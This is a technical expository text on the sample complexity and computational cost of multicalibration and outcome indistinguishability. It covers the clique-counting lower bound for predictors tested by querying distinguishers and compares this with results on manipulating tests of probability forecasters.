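Learning a predictor that passes under sample access takes more data than under no access, and until recently it was unclear how much data was required. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) answers this for the version of multicalibration that adds up the gaps over all scores in a group, which is the same as indistinguishability against distinguishers that may treat each score differently. Learning a predictor with total error ε takes on the order of 1/ε³ records, up to logarithmic factors, as long as the number of groups grows at most polynomially with 1/ε.

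When converted to the same measure of error, the original 2018 algorithm needs about 1/ε⁷ records, and methods from 2022 and 2023 need 1/ε⁴. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 10^14 and 10^8 records, compared with 10^6 for 1/ε³. Algorithms from 2025 reached 1/ε³, but the best lower bound that year, by Gibbs and Tibshirani, was 1/ε^(5/2). It applied only to predictors that always give the same score to the same file, so randomized predictors might have needed as little as 1/ε². The 2026 lower bound rules that out.

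Its proof uses m equally common types of patient, ordered so that the chance of survival rises in small steps from one type to the next. The heights of the steps encode about m hidden bits, each of which changes a probability by about 1/m. Telling two such probabilities apart for one type takes about m² records of that type. Only one record in m is of any given type, so recovering the hidden bits takes about m³ records.

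The proof must still show that a multicalibrated predictor has to recover them. Because survival rises along the line, any score is too high for patients before some point and too low for those after it. The proof defines a small family of groups that can be combined to approximate every such division. Large errors at any score would show up in at least one group. For the predictor to be multicalibrated on these groups, its total error must therefore be below about 1/m, apart from a logarithmic factor. Setting m to about 1/ε gives the bound of 1/ε³.

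The matching method reads the records one at a time and predicts each patient's outcome before seeing it, using K possible scores. Rounding to K scores causes an error of about 1/K, and noise in the T records adds about √(K/T). With K equal to the cube root of T, both are about T^(−1/3), so reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε³ records. The final predictor is a randomized mixture of the rules from all the rounds, so a hospital that runs it twice on the same file may get two different scores.

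With a fixed number of groups, the number of samples needed drops to the order of 1/ε². A hundred groups divide the patients into at most 2^100 cells, according to which groups they belong to, and the builder can estimate the average outcome in each cell. This takes fewer samples only when 1/ε is large compared with the number of cells. For realistic collections of groups, a factor like 2^100 is much larger than the factor of 1/ε it replaces.

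Programs that report more than a mean need even more records. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) considers reports in which each statistic may depend on the ones before it, as a variance depends on the mean. Under some regularity conditions, a report with k such statistics requires on the order of 1/ε^(k+2) records, up to logarithmic factors. A program that reports a patient's expected survival time and the mean absolute deviation from it needs about 1/ε⁴ records, and one that reports a mean, a variance and a skewness needs about 1/ε⁵. At ε = 0.1, each additional statistic multiplies the number of records needed by about ten.

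## Why passing a distinguisher that can query may be expensive

The sizes we found for predictor access are only upper bounds, but Dwork and colleagues prove that no construction can always give small predictors, assuming a well-studied counting problem is as hard as it appears. For some Natures, every predictor that passes against a few quick distinguishers that can query it takes far longer to run than the distinguishers do.

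The proof depends on distinguishers using the predictor's answers in their own calculations. Suppose that outcomes in one part of the population follow from an easy calculation, and outcomes in another part follow from a harder one that is quick given enough answers to the easy one. If the predictor gets the easy part right, a distinguisher can query it for those answers, finish the harder calculation and compare the result with the outcome. To pass, the predictor then has to get the harder part right as well. If a third part depends on the second in the same way, a fourth on the third, and so on, the predictor soon has to do calculations that no distinguisher could do alone.

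### Counting cliques

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges that join some pairs of them. If the vertices are people and edges join those who know each other, a k-clique is a group of k people who all know each other. For a fixed k, counting the k-cliques among V people by checking every group of k takes on the order of V^k steps. The fastest known method uses fast matrix multiplication and takes about V^(0.79k) steps when k is a multiple of three. Jianer Chen and colleagues showed in 2005 and 2006 that any method whose exponent grows more slowly than k would refute the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long it takes to solve the satisfiability problem.

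Counting k-cliques becomes easy for someone who can get counts of (k−1)-cliques. For each person u, let G(u) be the graph of the people u knows, with the edges between them. Every k-clique that contains u is u plus a (k−1)-clique in G(u), so

k · (number of k-cliques in G) = sum over all u of the number of (k−1)-cliques in G(u).

The factor k appears because the sum counts each k-clique once for each of its members. For example, suppose Ann, Ben, Cat and Dan all know each other, except Ben and Dan. There are two trios of mutual acquaintances, Ann and Cat with Ben, and Ann and Cat with Dan. Among the people Ann knows, two pairs know each other, and the same is true for Cat. Ben and Dan each know one such pair. The sum is 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6, which is three times the number of trios.

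For a graph with V vertices, the identity requires counts for V smaller graphs. Writing down those graphs takes on the order of V³ steps, since each has up to about V² pairs of vertices to list.

### A Nature made of graphs

Dwork and colleagues use this problem to define a Nature. An individual consists of a block number j from 1 to k and a graph on V vertices. All blocks are equally common, and in block j the outcome depends on the number of j-cliques in the graph.

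A count has many bits but an outcome has only one, so the file also contains a random string r with as many bits as the count. The outcome is 1 if the count has an odd number of 1s in the positions where r has a 1. Goldreich and Levin introduced this device in 1989. Anyone who can work out the outcome for every r can recover the whole count, because an r whose only 1 is in the fifth position gives the fifth bit. For 12-cliques among 1,000 people, this takes 91 questions, one for each bit.

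The function f_j gives the outcomes in block j. Nature is deterministic, so p\* equals f_j on that block. The proof needs three properties of the chain f_1, ..., f_k.

The functions must get harder from f_1 to f_k. A distinguisher must be able to compute f_1 alone, and f_k must be hard even for randomised algorithms. Here f_1 depends only on the number of vertices, while f_k is about as hard as counting k-cliques.

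An algorithm that can look up values of f_(j−1) must be able to compute f_j quickly. The neighbour-graph identity provides this reduction from each function to the one before.

**A reduction from worst-case to average-case inputs.** If a program computes f_j correctly for most inputs from some distribution, we must be able to use it to compute f_j for any input. A simpler function shows how this can work. Suppose f(x) is 1 when a fixed subset of the file x contains an odd number of yeses. To compute f(x), we can choose a random file r and form a second file by flipping every answer in x where r has a yes. If the program answers correctly on both r and the second file, its answers differ exactly when f(x) is 1. Each of these two files is uniformly random on its own, so a program that is wrong on 6% of files gets both right at least 88% of the time, whatever x is.

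Goldreich and Rothblum found a reduction of this kind for clique counts in 2018. It works for a particular distribution of graphs, and Nature draws its individuals from that distribution. If a program counts correctly on a little more than three quarters of these graphs, the reduction can use it to compute the count for any graph with probability at least 2/3. The reduction takes about V² steps, and the number of queries it makes to the program grows only like a power of log V.

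The random string r lowers the error that the reduction can tolerate. To recover one bit of a count from a program that is sometimes wrong, we query the program on r and on r with that bit flipped, then compare the answers. If the program is right for more than three quarters of the strings r, both answers are right more than half the time, and a majority over many random r gives the correct bit. If fewer than 1/16 of all pairs of a graph and a string have wrong answers, fewer than a quarter of the graphs can have errors on more than a quarter of their strings. The predictor can therefore be wrong on almost 1/16 of a block and still be useful for computing counts.

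### The distinguishers

There is one distinguisher for each block, and it answers 0 on cases from all other blocks. The first one, A_1, computes f_1 and answers 1 if the outcome agrees. For j ≥ 2, A_j does the following with a case from block j:

1. It forms the neighbour graphs and lists the values of f_(j−1) it needs to compute f_j.
2. It finds each value with the worst-case to average-case reduction, sending the reduction's queries to the predictor as cases from block j−1 and rounding the scores to 0 or 1.
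3. It repeats step 2 many times for each value and takes the majority.
4. It computes f_j from these values and answers 1 if the outcome agrees.

A_j looks up about V values, each in about V² steps, so it takes about V³ steps and makes about V queries, ignoring powers of log V. These numbers stay the same as the cliques get larger, because the predictor counts the smaller ones.

The queries depend on the case, since the distinguisher can't form the neighbour graphs until it sees the graph. A board that had to ask all its questions before seeing the case could not use this method.

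### The induction

Dwork and colleagues show, block by block, that if a predictor passes against all k distinguishers with tolerance ε = 1/(100k), its rounded scores must be mostly right.

Block 1 contains 1/k of all cases, and A_1 answers 1 on every real case in it. Since the predictor passes, A_1 answers 1 on at least 1/k − 1/(100k) = 0.99/k of simulated cases, so at most 1% of the simulated outcomes in block 1 are wrong. A score on the wrong side of 1/2 gives a wrong outcome at least half the time, so at most 2% of the cases in the block have one. The rounded scores are therefore right on at least 98% of block 1.

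For a later block j, assume that the rounded scores are right on at least 94% of block j−1. The reduction tolerates an error rate of 6.25%, so each run returns the right value with probability at least 2/3. Suppose that A_j needs 1,000 values and takes a majority vote over about 200 runs for each. Each vote is then wrong with probability below 1 in 100,000, so the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 1%. A_j therefore computes f_j correctly with probability at least 99% on every graph in the block.

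Within block j, A_j answers 1 on at least 99% of real cases. Passing allows a difference of one percentage point, so it answers 1 on at least 98% of simulated cases. When a simulated outcome is wrong, A_j answers 1 at most 1% of the time. At most 3% of the simulated outcomes can therefore be wrong, so at most 6% of the scores are on the wrong side of 1/2. The rounded scores are right on at least 94% of block j, and the same argument applies to the next block. (A more exact calculation gives about 96%, so there is some room to spare.)

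The general theorem, as printed, requires a chain that tolerates an error rate of at most 6%. The proof instead requires a chain that tolerates at least 6%, and this chain meets that condition.

Without step 3 and the reduction in step 2, the errors would quickly become too large. If each answer were wrong 6% of the time, independently of the others, ten answers would all be right only 54% of the time, and a hundred only 0.2%. The reduction and the majority vote remove these errors before A_j uses the values. The error rate in block j−1 then affects the bound for block j only if it exceeds 6.25%.

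That bound also doesn't depend on earlier blocks, because A_j compares its result with Nature's outcomes in block j. One of the three percentage points comes from the tolerance and two come from A_j's own mistakes, so the total is the same for block 50 as for block 2. Rounding introduces a factor of two once in each block. It also makes a score of 0.7 as useful to the next distinguisher as a score of 1, so the predictor doesn't have to be certain.

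After the last block, we know the predictor's rounded scores agree with f_k on at least 94% of cases. Using the reduction again, we can compute f_k for any graph by running the predictor a small number of times. The predictor therefore needs almost as much time as counting k-cliques does.

In the hidden-halves example, a predictor that was wrong by 1/2 on everyone passed at all four levels. Here, a predictor that passes must be close to p\* in every block, although the distinguishers are much too weak to compute p\* in the later blocks. This is because Nature also draws graphs from the easy blocks. If it drew them only from block k, no distinguisher would check the predictor's answers about smaller cliques, and A_k couldn't rely on them.

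### The theorem and when it has content

Theorem 5 assumes that for some α > 0, no randomised algorithm counts k-cliques in a graph with V vertices in fewer than about V^(αk) steps. Under this assumption, there are a Nature and a class of distinguishers, each taking about V³ steps and making about V queries, such that any predictor that passes with ε = 1/(100k) must take at least V^(αk) steps, up to a fixed power of log V. The printed theorem uses d for the number of vertices. If d is the length of the file, as elsewhere, then V is roughly √d.

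The result holds for infinitely many values of V, though perhaps not for all, and ε does not depend on V. The theorem is about the running time of a single algorithm that works for every V. Dwork and colleagues note that a similar bound holds for circuits if clique counting also needs large circuits. For a fixed k, a computer can generate Nature's cases in polynomial time by counting cliques directly.

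The bound matters only when V^(αk) is larger than the distinguishers' V³. If the fastest known method is the best possible, α is about 0.79, and counting triangles (k = 3) takes only V^2.37 steps. The smallest multiple of three for which the bound exceeds V³ is k = 6, where the bound is V^4.74 steps and ε = 1/600. The theorem gives no bound for ε = 0.1, the tolerance we used when we calculated a predictor size of 10^46 gates.

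The constant 100 is not essential. If the distinguishers repeat their lookups often enough to make their own errors negligible, the induction works for any tolerance below about 1/(32k). But a tolerance of 1/(2k) is too large for any version of this proof, because each block is only 1/k of the population, so no A_j has an advantage above 1/(2k) if every score is 1/2.

### Comparing the costs

With V = 1,000, and ignoring constants and powers of log V, each distinguisher takes about 10^9 steps. The table compares three numbers. The first is a predictor size that is enough to pass all sample-access distinguishers with 10^9 gates. The second is the time a predictor needs to pass the k querying distinguishers, if known clique-counting methods are the best possible. The third is the upper bound from Algorithm 1 for distinguishers with 1,000 queries. The theorem is about large V, so the table only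 illustrates how the bounds behave.

| k | ε | Enough with sample access | Needed with queries | Upper bound with queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/600 | 4 × 10^14 | 2 × 10^14 | about 10^400,000 |
| 9 | 1/900 | 8 × 10^14 | 2 × 10^21 | about 10^890,000 |
| 12 | 1/1,200 | 10^15 | 3 × 10^28 | about 10^1,600,000 |

For k = 6, V = 1,000 is too small to show a difference between sample access and queries. At k = 12, the predictor needs about 10^13 times as much computation to withstand queries as to withstand sample access. For a fixed k, the gap also widens with V, because the sample-access bound grows like V³ and the computation needed with queries grows like V^(0.79k).

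This separates sample access from predictor access. A builder can make a predictor with 10^15 gates that passes against every sample-access distinguisher with 10^9 gates. That predictor is too small to count 12-cliques, so at least one of the twelve querying distinguishers must have an advantage above 1/1,200. We can identify one such distinguisher, the one for the first block in which the predictor's rounded scores are right less than 94% of the time. The scores in the previous block are accurate enough that this distinguisher can use them to compute the true outcomes and detect the errors.

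Dwork and colleagues take the separation as a rigorous argument that auditors of prediction algorithms should at least be able to query them. The separation shows that, for the same amount of computing, an auditor with query access can expose a predictor that no auditor with sample access could, but not how often this happens with the risk scores that courts or hospitals use.

With no access, the tolerance ε contributes only the factor of about 1/ε² that we found earlier. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) derives a lower bound of this order from leakage simulation, the cryptographic problem of faking leaked information that limited observers can't tell from the real thing, and extends it to multiaccurate predictors. When the distinguisher can query the predictor, 1/ε appears in the exponent instead.

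### The gap between the exponents

The lower bound for queries is V^(αk) with k = 1/(100ε). In terms of the file length d, this is d^Ω(1/ε), where Ω(1/ε) means at least a constant times 1/ε. The upper bound for distinguishers of polynomial size is d^O(1/ε²). Dwork and colleagues call their construction optimal up to polynomial factors, which is fair if it means that the exponent has to grow with 1/ε. But for a tolerance of 1/1,200, the exponent in the lower bound is proportional to 1,200, while the exponent in the upper bound is proportional to 1.44 million.

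For the clique Natures, the upper bound is far too high. A predictor that counts the cliques is equal to p\*, so it passes every distinguisher, and it takes only about V^(0.79k) steps. The lower bound is therefore almost exact for these Natures, and Dwork and colleagues conclude that passing is as hard as computing p\*, up to small factors.

Algorithm 1 makes more updates than necessary here because each distinguisher sees only 1/k of the population. With k = 12, a block whose scores are all 1/2 gives its distinguisher an advantage of 1/24, so the first update moves those scores by only 1/48. Bringing the advantage below 1/1,200 takes about 92 updates per block, or about 1,100 in total, and the size bound counts each update as a new layer of queries. A builder who knew about the blocks could correct each one with a single large update. With only k layers, the same recurrence would give a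 size of roughly V^(k+3), with an exponent proportional to 1/ε. The two bounds leave open whether a similar shortcut exists for every Nature.

A longer chain can't raise the lower bound enough to close the gap. If a block holds less than 2ε of the population, a predictor can give it scores of 1/2 without its distinguisher gaining an advantage above ε. A chain in which each distinguisher checks one block can therefore have at most 1/(2ε) useful blocks. Proving a lower bound with 1/ε² in the exponent would take a different kind of Nature, or distinguishers that combine errors from several blocks.

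### A version with a weaker assumption

Theorem 6 replaces the assumption about cliques with BPP ≠ PSPACE. BPP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. PSPACE is the class of problems that algorithms can solve with polynomial memory, however long they take. Most complexity theorists believe PSPACE is much larger.

The assumption that BPP ≠ PSPACE is milder than the one about cliques, which implies it. Counting cliques of any size takes only polynomial memory, so if BPP equalled PSPACE, a randomised algorithm could count k-cliques in V^c steps, with the same c for every k. That would contradict the clique assumption, under which the exponent keeps growing with k.

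The proof again needs a chain of functions, and games are one possible source. Let f_j decide whether the player to move can win from a position with j moves left. That player wins if some move leads to a position with j−1 moves left from which the opponent loses, so f_j reduces to f_(j−1). Many games of this kind are among the hardest problems in PSPACE, but they don't come with a reduction from worst-case to average-case inputs. Trevisan and Vadhan constructed a PSPACE-complete problem that has both reductions. Their worst-case to average-case reduction tolerates only a small error rate that shrinks as the input grows. Dwork and colleagues use an earlier result by Sudan, Trevisan and Vadhan to raise that rate to a constant just below 1/4.

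The conclusion is that for some Nature and a polynomial number of distinguishers, each running in polynomial time, no polynomial-time predictor passes. This differs from the clique theorem in three ways:

- **Cost of the predictor.** For a fixed k, the clique theorem allows predictors that run in polynomial time, as long as the exponent is large enough. The PSPACE theorem rules out every polynomial.
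- **Tolerance.** The chain has a number of blocks m that grows with the length of the file, so ε shrinks as files get longer. The corollary in the full version prints ε = 1/m, but the general theorem it relies on gives 1/(100m).
- **Nature.** Generating the outcomes takes exponential time with the method in the paper, while the clique Nature takes only polynomial time. Drawing the individuals is still easy.

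A theorem can rule out all predictors of polynomial size only if the tolerance ε shrinks as d grows. For any constant ε, Algorithm 1 gives a predictor of size s·q^O(1/ε²), however complicated Nature is, and this size is polynomial in d whenever s and q are.

### Whether a different guarantee avoids the bound

The bound also applies to Dwork and Tankala's supersimulators. Their size may depend on Nature, but the clique theorem fixes a particular Nature and covers every predictor for it.

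The theorem limits how small supersimulators can be. Suppose a predictor with S gates fools all circuits up to a little more than V times its size. As we saw, it then also passes against distinguishers that make about V queries, such as A_j. If clique counting needs large circuits, S must be at least about V^(αk). Dwork and Tankala allow the predictor's size to reach a limit that grows rapidly as ε shrinks. The clique Natures show that this limit must grow at least like V^Ω(1/ε).

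The bound also doesn't apply to every Nature. In ordinary medical data, there is no reason to expect a chain of a dozen patient groups in which each group's outcomes can be quickly calculated from those of a simpler group, so Algorithm 1 may stop early and leave a small predictor, even if the board can make queries. But under the clique assumption, no builder can promise every client a predictor that passes when the board can query and whose size is a fixed polynomial in s and 1/ε.

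Other problems could give chains closer to familiar calculations. Dwork and colleagues suggest algebraic versions of k-SUM and k-orthogonal vectors, and also the permanent. For a table of zeros and ones, the permanent counts the ways to assign j patients to j beds when each patient can use only some of the beds. Choosing a bed for the first patient leaves the same problem with j−1 patients. They chose cliques because the known upper and lower bounds for counting them are close together. Several newer worst-case to average-case reductions for clique counting work only if the error rate shrinks as the graph grows, so it is unclear whether this proof can use them.

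These theorems don't show that passing distinguishers that read the predictor's code takes a larger predictor than passing distinguishers that only query it. To show that, we would need a Nature for which some predictor much easier to compute than p\* passes the querying distinguishers, while every predictor that passes the code-reading ones is much larger than that one.

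## How forecasters were tested before

The question of what a judge may see is older than outcome indistinguishability. Since the 1980s, statisticians and economists have studied a forecaster who announces each evening the probability of rain the next day, and a tester who passes or fails the forecaster by comparing the forecasts with the weather. The forecaster has only the past weather to go on, not patient files, and tomorrow's weather may depend on the past in any way.

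### Calibration and the forecasts actually made

In 1982 Philip Dawid proposed that probability forecasts should at least be calibrated. In the long run, for example, it should rain on about 30% of the days with a forecast close to 30%. He proved that a forecaster who knows Nature's probabilities and announces them will be calibrated in the long run. Later authors also required calibration on chosen sets of days, such as odd-numbered days or days that follow forty wet ones. Dwork and colleagues regard this requirement as the counterpart of multicalibration.

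Dawid also put forward the prequential principle, under which the tester may use only the announced forecasts and the weather that followed. A complete theory of the weather gives a probability of rain after every possible history. It contains one forecast for Wednesday in case Tuesday is wet and another in case Tuesday is dry, but the forecaster announces only one of them. Two theories that gave the same forecast on every actual day therefore get the same verdict, even if their forecasts would have differed had the weather been different.

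### Passing without knowledge

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be calibrated on every possible sequence of wet and dry days, but only by randomising. If the forecasts follow a fixed rule, there is a sequence on which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so the forecasts aren't calibrated. When the forecaster draws each forecast at random, the sequence can't be matched to the draws in this way.

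Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that the problem extends beyond calibration. Suppose a test ends after a fixed number of days, and a forecaster who announces Nature's true probabilities passes it with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever those probabilities are. Then a forecaster who knows nothing about Nature can randomise forecasts so as to pass with probability at least 1 − ε on every sequence of weather.

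The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster, who tries to pass, and Nature, which tries to make the forecaster fail. If Nature had to reveal its probabilities first, the forecaster could repeat them and pass with probability at least 1 − ε. By the minimax theorem, if both players may randomise, the forecaster can guarantee the same probability of passing without knowing Nature's choice. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right randomisation.

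Passing a test can mean very little, as a simple example shows. The tester writes down one particular sequence of weather for the next twenty days. She fails the forecaster only if that sequence occurs and his forecasts gave it a probability below 5%. A forecaster with the true probabilities fails less than 5% of the time. An ignorant forecaster who knows the test can forecast the tester's sequence with complete certainty. He then passes whatever the weather, because he can fail only if that sequence occurs, and he gave it a probability of 100%. His forecasts may still have been wrong on nearly every day.

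In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) explain why this matters to someone hiring an expert. Suppose the tester pays a fee of 10 for a theory and charges a penalty of 100 if the theory fails a test with ε = 0.05. A knowledgeable forecaster can expect to gain at least 10 − 5 = 5. If the test is manipulable, an ignorant forecaster can pass it by Sandroni's method and also expect at least 5. Both would accept the contract, so the tester learns nothing from a forecaster's acceptance.

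Keeping the exact test secret doesn't prevent manipulation of tests that follow the prequential principle. In Ehud Lehrer's *Any Inspection is Manipulable* (2001), the inspector draws a calibration test at random from a known distribution. A forecaster who knows only that distribution can pass almost every test she might draw, whatever the outcomes. He can even pass every calibration test a computer could run, but only with forecasts that no computer could produce.

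Letting the tester wait forever before deciding does not help either. In *Many inspections are manipulable*, Shmaya (2008) considers tests that use the whole infinite sequence of next-day forecasts and weather. He proves that if a true forecaster passes with probability at least 1 − ε, an ignorant one can pass with probability at least 1 − ε − δ on every sequence, for any δ > 0. The theorem covers all Borel tests, meaning those built from conditions on finitely many days in countably many steps of "and", "or" and "not". The proof uses a result by Donald Martin on infinite games instead of the minimax theorem.

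### Showing the tester the whole theory

The results change if the forecaster has to hand over his entire theory at the start. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg showed in 2006 that there is then a test that rejects the true theory with probability zero and that nobody can manipulate. However the forecaster randomises over theories, he is certain to fail on uncountably many sequences. Their proof assumes the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. Olszewski and Sandroni point out that the tester could not use this test even in simple cases. For example, if the theory treats each day's rain as a fair coin toss and it rains on two days out of every three in a fixed pattern, no researcher can determine whether the theory fails the test.

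Olszewski and Sandroni give an explicit test that doesn't need the continuum hypothesis. It works as follows.

1. The tester fixes a list of weather sequences that comes as close as we like to any possible sequence. All sequences with only finitely many wet days will do.
2. For the i-th sequence on the list and each whole number k, she uses the theory to find a waiting time. This is the first day t such that the theory gives a probability of at most 1/2^(k+i) to weather that matches the sequence up to day t and departs from it later.
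3. She fails the theory if the actual weather is not on the list and, for every k, matches some sequence on the list for at least its waiting time.

A true theory fails with probability at most the sum of 1/2^(k+i) over all i, which is 1/2^k. This holds for every k, so the probability is zero. If the forecaster instead draws his theory at random, the tester can find, for each sequence on the list, a waiting time long enough for almost all the theories he might draw. The forecaster is then certain to fail if the weather keeps matching listed sequences for such long stretches. The weather sequences that do this form a large set in the topological sense, although the process that generates the weather may produce them with probability zero.

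The waiting times depend on forecasts for weather that never occurs. To find how likely the weather is to depart from the i-th sequence after day t, the tester needs the theory's forecasts for all later days along that sequence, even though the real weather may have departed from it long before.

For the fair-coin theory, the waiting times are exactly k + i days. If we order the list by the date of the last wet day, a sequence whose last wet day is day n is among the first 2^n. The theory therefore fails if it rains only on day 1, day 10, day 10,000, some day after day 2^10,000, and so on with ever longer gaps. But it passes if two wet days and one dry day repeat forever, a record that anybody would doubt a fair coin produced. This weather never stays dry long enough to match a listed sequence for its waiting time.

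Olszewski and Sandroni cite a result that limits every test of this kind, including theirs. For any finite list of processes that might generate the weather, an ignorant forecaster can randomise his forecasts so that he is very likely to pass under each of them. They therefore don't claim that such a forecaster is likely to fail their test. The tester can make the test harder by combining it with others, such as calibration, and the combination still can't be manipulated.

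### How far this resembles querying a predictor

A tester who follows the prequential principle is like a distinguisher with sample access, which sees only the score of the case at hand. A tester who holds the whole theory is like a distinguisher with predictor access, which can query the score of a hypothetical patient. In both forecast testing and outcome indistinguishability, the judge can gain from answers about cases that did not arise, though the forecasting results also depend on other conditions.

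| What the tester uses | When she may decide | Can an ignorant forecaster always manipulate the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Announced forecasts | After a fixed number of days | Yes (Sandroni) |
| Announced forecasts | Possibly never, but the test is Borel | Yes (Shmaya) |
| Announced forecasts | Possibly never, and the test may not be Borel | No (Shmaya) |
| All forecasts up to the day she rejects, including those for other weather | Any rejection on some finite day | Yes (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) |
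| The whole theory | Possibly never | No (Dekel and Feinberg; Olszewski and Sandroni) |

In the fourth row, the tester can ask what the forecaster would have said if Tuesday had been wet, and she still can't catch him. To catch him, she needs his forecasts for days after her verdict. One version of Olszewski and Sandroni's test rejects after finitely many days and still can't be manipulated, but its verdict depends on what the theory implies about later days. The querying distinguishers for clique counts, by contrast, gain an advantage from a limited number of queries about other graphs.

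Shmaya gives an example in which the unlimited future matters even though the tester sees only announced forecasts. Every evening, the forecaster states the probability that it will rain on infinitely many days. He passes if his forecasts converge to the right answer, 1 or 0. Someone who knows the true probabilities passes with probability 1. Any fixed forecasting rule fails if it stays dry until the forecast falls below 50%, rains for one day, and then stays dry until the next forecast below 50%. If the forecast falls below 50% infinitely often, it rains infinitely often, but the forecasts don't converge to 1. Otherwise, it eventually stays dry forever, but the forecasts don't converge to 0. A forecaster who doesn't know the true probabilities can do a little better by randomising, but can't guarantee more than a one-half chance of passing.

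In tests of forecasters, access determines whether somebody without any knowledge can pass. In outcome indistinguishability, at every access level some predictor passes against a limited class of distinguishers, and access determines how large that predictor may have to be. Its builder has records of Nature's outcomes, whereas a forecaster without knowledge must be ready for every possible sequence of outcomes. The theorems above put no limit on computation and treat a theory as a function, so none of the tests uses anything like code access.

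An auditor who applied the prequential principle to a risk program would have to ignore any answers it gave about invented patients. Olszewski and Sandroni conclude that their results pose a difficulty for the principle, but they expect that it may disappear under other conditions, such as a restriction on the theories a forecaster may announce. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) constructs a prequential test that can't be manipulated if every theory must be exchangeable, meaning that the order of wet and dry days doesn't affect a sequence's probability. This setting is closer to outcome indistinguishability, where the cases are independent draws from one distribution. This result also doesn't establish how likely an uninformed forecaster is to fail.

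### Limits on the forecaster's computation

The other condition is that the forecaster has limited computing power. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, Fortnow and Vohra (2009) showed that Sandroni's ignorant forecaster may need to solve very hard problems, even when the test runs quickly and uses only announced forecasts.

Their 2006 version begins with tests that take somewhat more time than the forecaster. The tester can run a forecasting algorithm herself and choose for each day whichever weather it gives the lower probability, or either if both are at 50%. After twenty days, the algorithm has given the resulting sequence a probability of at most 1/2^20, or about one in a million. The tester writes this sequence down for the test from the earlier example, which fails a forecaster who gives the written-down weather less than 5%, so the algorithm fails if this weather occurs. An ignorant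 forecaster could pass by forecasting the sequence with certainty, but he would have to compute it.

The next test uses factoring. The tester reads wet and dry days as ones and zeros, which may encode a number m followed by its prime factors. She fails the forecaster only if the factors are correct and the forecasts he made after seeing m gave them a probability below ε. A forecaster who gives the true probabilities fails with probability below ε, because each m has only one correct factorisation and he fails only if it appears when its probability was below ε.

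An ignorant forecaster has to pass for every m, so his forecasts must give the correct factors of m a probability of at least ε. We can then factor m by drawing digits according to his forecasts and multiplying to check the result. With ε = 0.05, this takes about 20 attempts on average. An efficient forecaster who passed would give us an efficient way to factor large numbers, which would break many commercial encryption schemes.

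Fortnow and Vohra strengthen this result with an interactive proof, a conversation in which a prover with unlimited computing power convinces a limited verifier that a statement is true. The sequence of weather outcomes now encodes such a conversation. To pass on every sequence, the forecaster has to give the prover's correct messages a high enough probability that his forecasts can be used in place of the prover. Every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof, so a forecaster who always passes could be used to solve any of them.

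Dwork and colleagues' second lower bound also reaches PSPACE, but their predictor has to pass for one particular Nature and can be wrong on some cases. They therefore need a reduction from worst-case to average-case inputs. Fortnow and Vohra don't need one because their forecaster must succeed on every sequence. That requirement also explains how a test that uses only announced forecasts can be so hard to pass. With sample access, a predictor with on the order of s/ε² gates is always enough, but its builder may fit it to the Nature in question.

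### Tests and distinguishers

Papers on indistinguishability often call distinguishers "tests", but Dwork and colleagues separate the two. A higher chance of passing a test is always better for the forecaster, whereas a predictor fails if a distinguisher answers 1 too often or too rarely on the predictor's outcomes.

Their example is a distinguisher that compares the survival rates of women and men. Suppose 80% of women and 30% of men survive. The distinguisher reads many cases, measures the gap between the two rates, and answers 0 with probability equal to the gap. On real outcomes, it answers 1 about half the time. If a predictor gives everyone a 55% chance, the two rates are nearly equal in the simulated records, and the distinguisher almost always answers 1. Its advantage is therefore about 0.5. If we treated 1 as a pass, the predictor would pass more often than Nature because it ignores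 a real difference between women and men.

Tests in the forecasting literature also have to pass a true forecaster with high probability, whatever Nature is. Otherwise we would learn little about a forecaster from a failure. Sandroni's theorem guarantees an ignorant forecaster a chance of passing only at least as high as a true forecaster's chance under the worst Nature for the test. For the comparison of women and men, that chance is zero, because a true forecaster would fail if all women survived and no men did. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for this test.

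Many properties of data are easy to express with distinguishers but hard to express with tests. Dwork and colleagues also find the equivalence between sample access and multicalibration interesting because it turns any class of distinguishers with sample access into a collection of calibration tests, all of which Nature's own probabilities pass.

### Showing the distinguisher the true probabilities

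Forecasting theory often assumes that the true probabilities exist and asks how a forecaster who announced them would do. Dwork and colleagues use the same comparison to define prediction indistinguishability. The distinguisher receives a patient's file, the real outcome, and a number that is either Nature's probability or the predictor's. The predictor passes against a class A if

| Pr[D(i, o*, p*(i)) = 1] − Pr[D(i, o*, p(i)) = 1] | ≤ ε for every D in A.

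The outcome is real in both cases, and only the number changes. In outcome indistinguishability, the number is the same and the outcome changes.

One simple distinguisher is enough to make this too demanding. It answers 0 with a probability equal to the distance between the outcome and the number it receives. If a patient survived and the number is 0.7, for example, it answers 0 with probability 0.3. Given the number p(i), it answers 1 with probability p\*(i)·p(i) + (1 − p\*(i))·(1 − p(i)). Its advantage is therefore the absolute value of the average of

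(p\*(i) − p(i)) · (2p\*(i) − 1).

When p\*(i) is 1 or 0, the second factor is 1 or −1 and always has the same sign as the error, so errors cannot cancel and the advantage equals the average absolute error. In the hidden-halves example, the constant prediction of 1/2 passes at all four access levels, but this distinguisher has an advantage of 1/2 against it.

Proposition 3.2 extends this to a nearly deterministic Nature. If p\* differs from some function with values 0 and 1 by at most τ on average, a predictor that passes against this one distinguisher has an average error of at most 4τ + ε. (The last line of the printed proof has +4τ where the argument needs −4τ.) The distinguisher can fail when p\* is far from every such function. For example, if every patient has a probability of exactly 1/2, the second factor is always zero and the distinguisher has no advantage against any predictor.

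Between these extremes, some errors can cancel. Suppose each patient has a 90% or a 10% chance of survival. A predictor gives 1 to nine in ten of the first group and 0 to the rest, and does the reverse for the second group. Its average error is 0.18, yet the distinguisher answers 1 with probability 0.82 in both cases. With τ = 0.1, the bound allows an error of up to 0.4.

No efficient predictor can pass when p\* is a deterministic function that efficient algorithms can't predict. If p\* is a completely random function with values 0 and 1, even a builder with unlimited computation has to see the outcomes of nearly all possible files.

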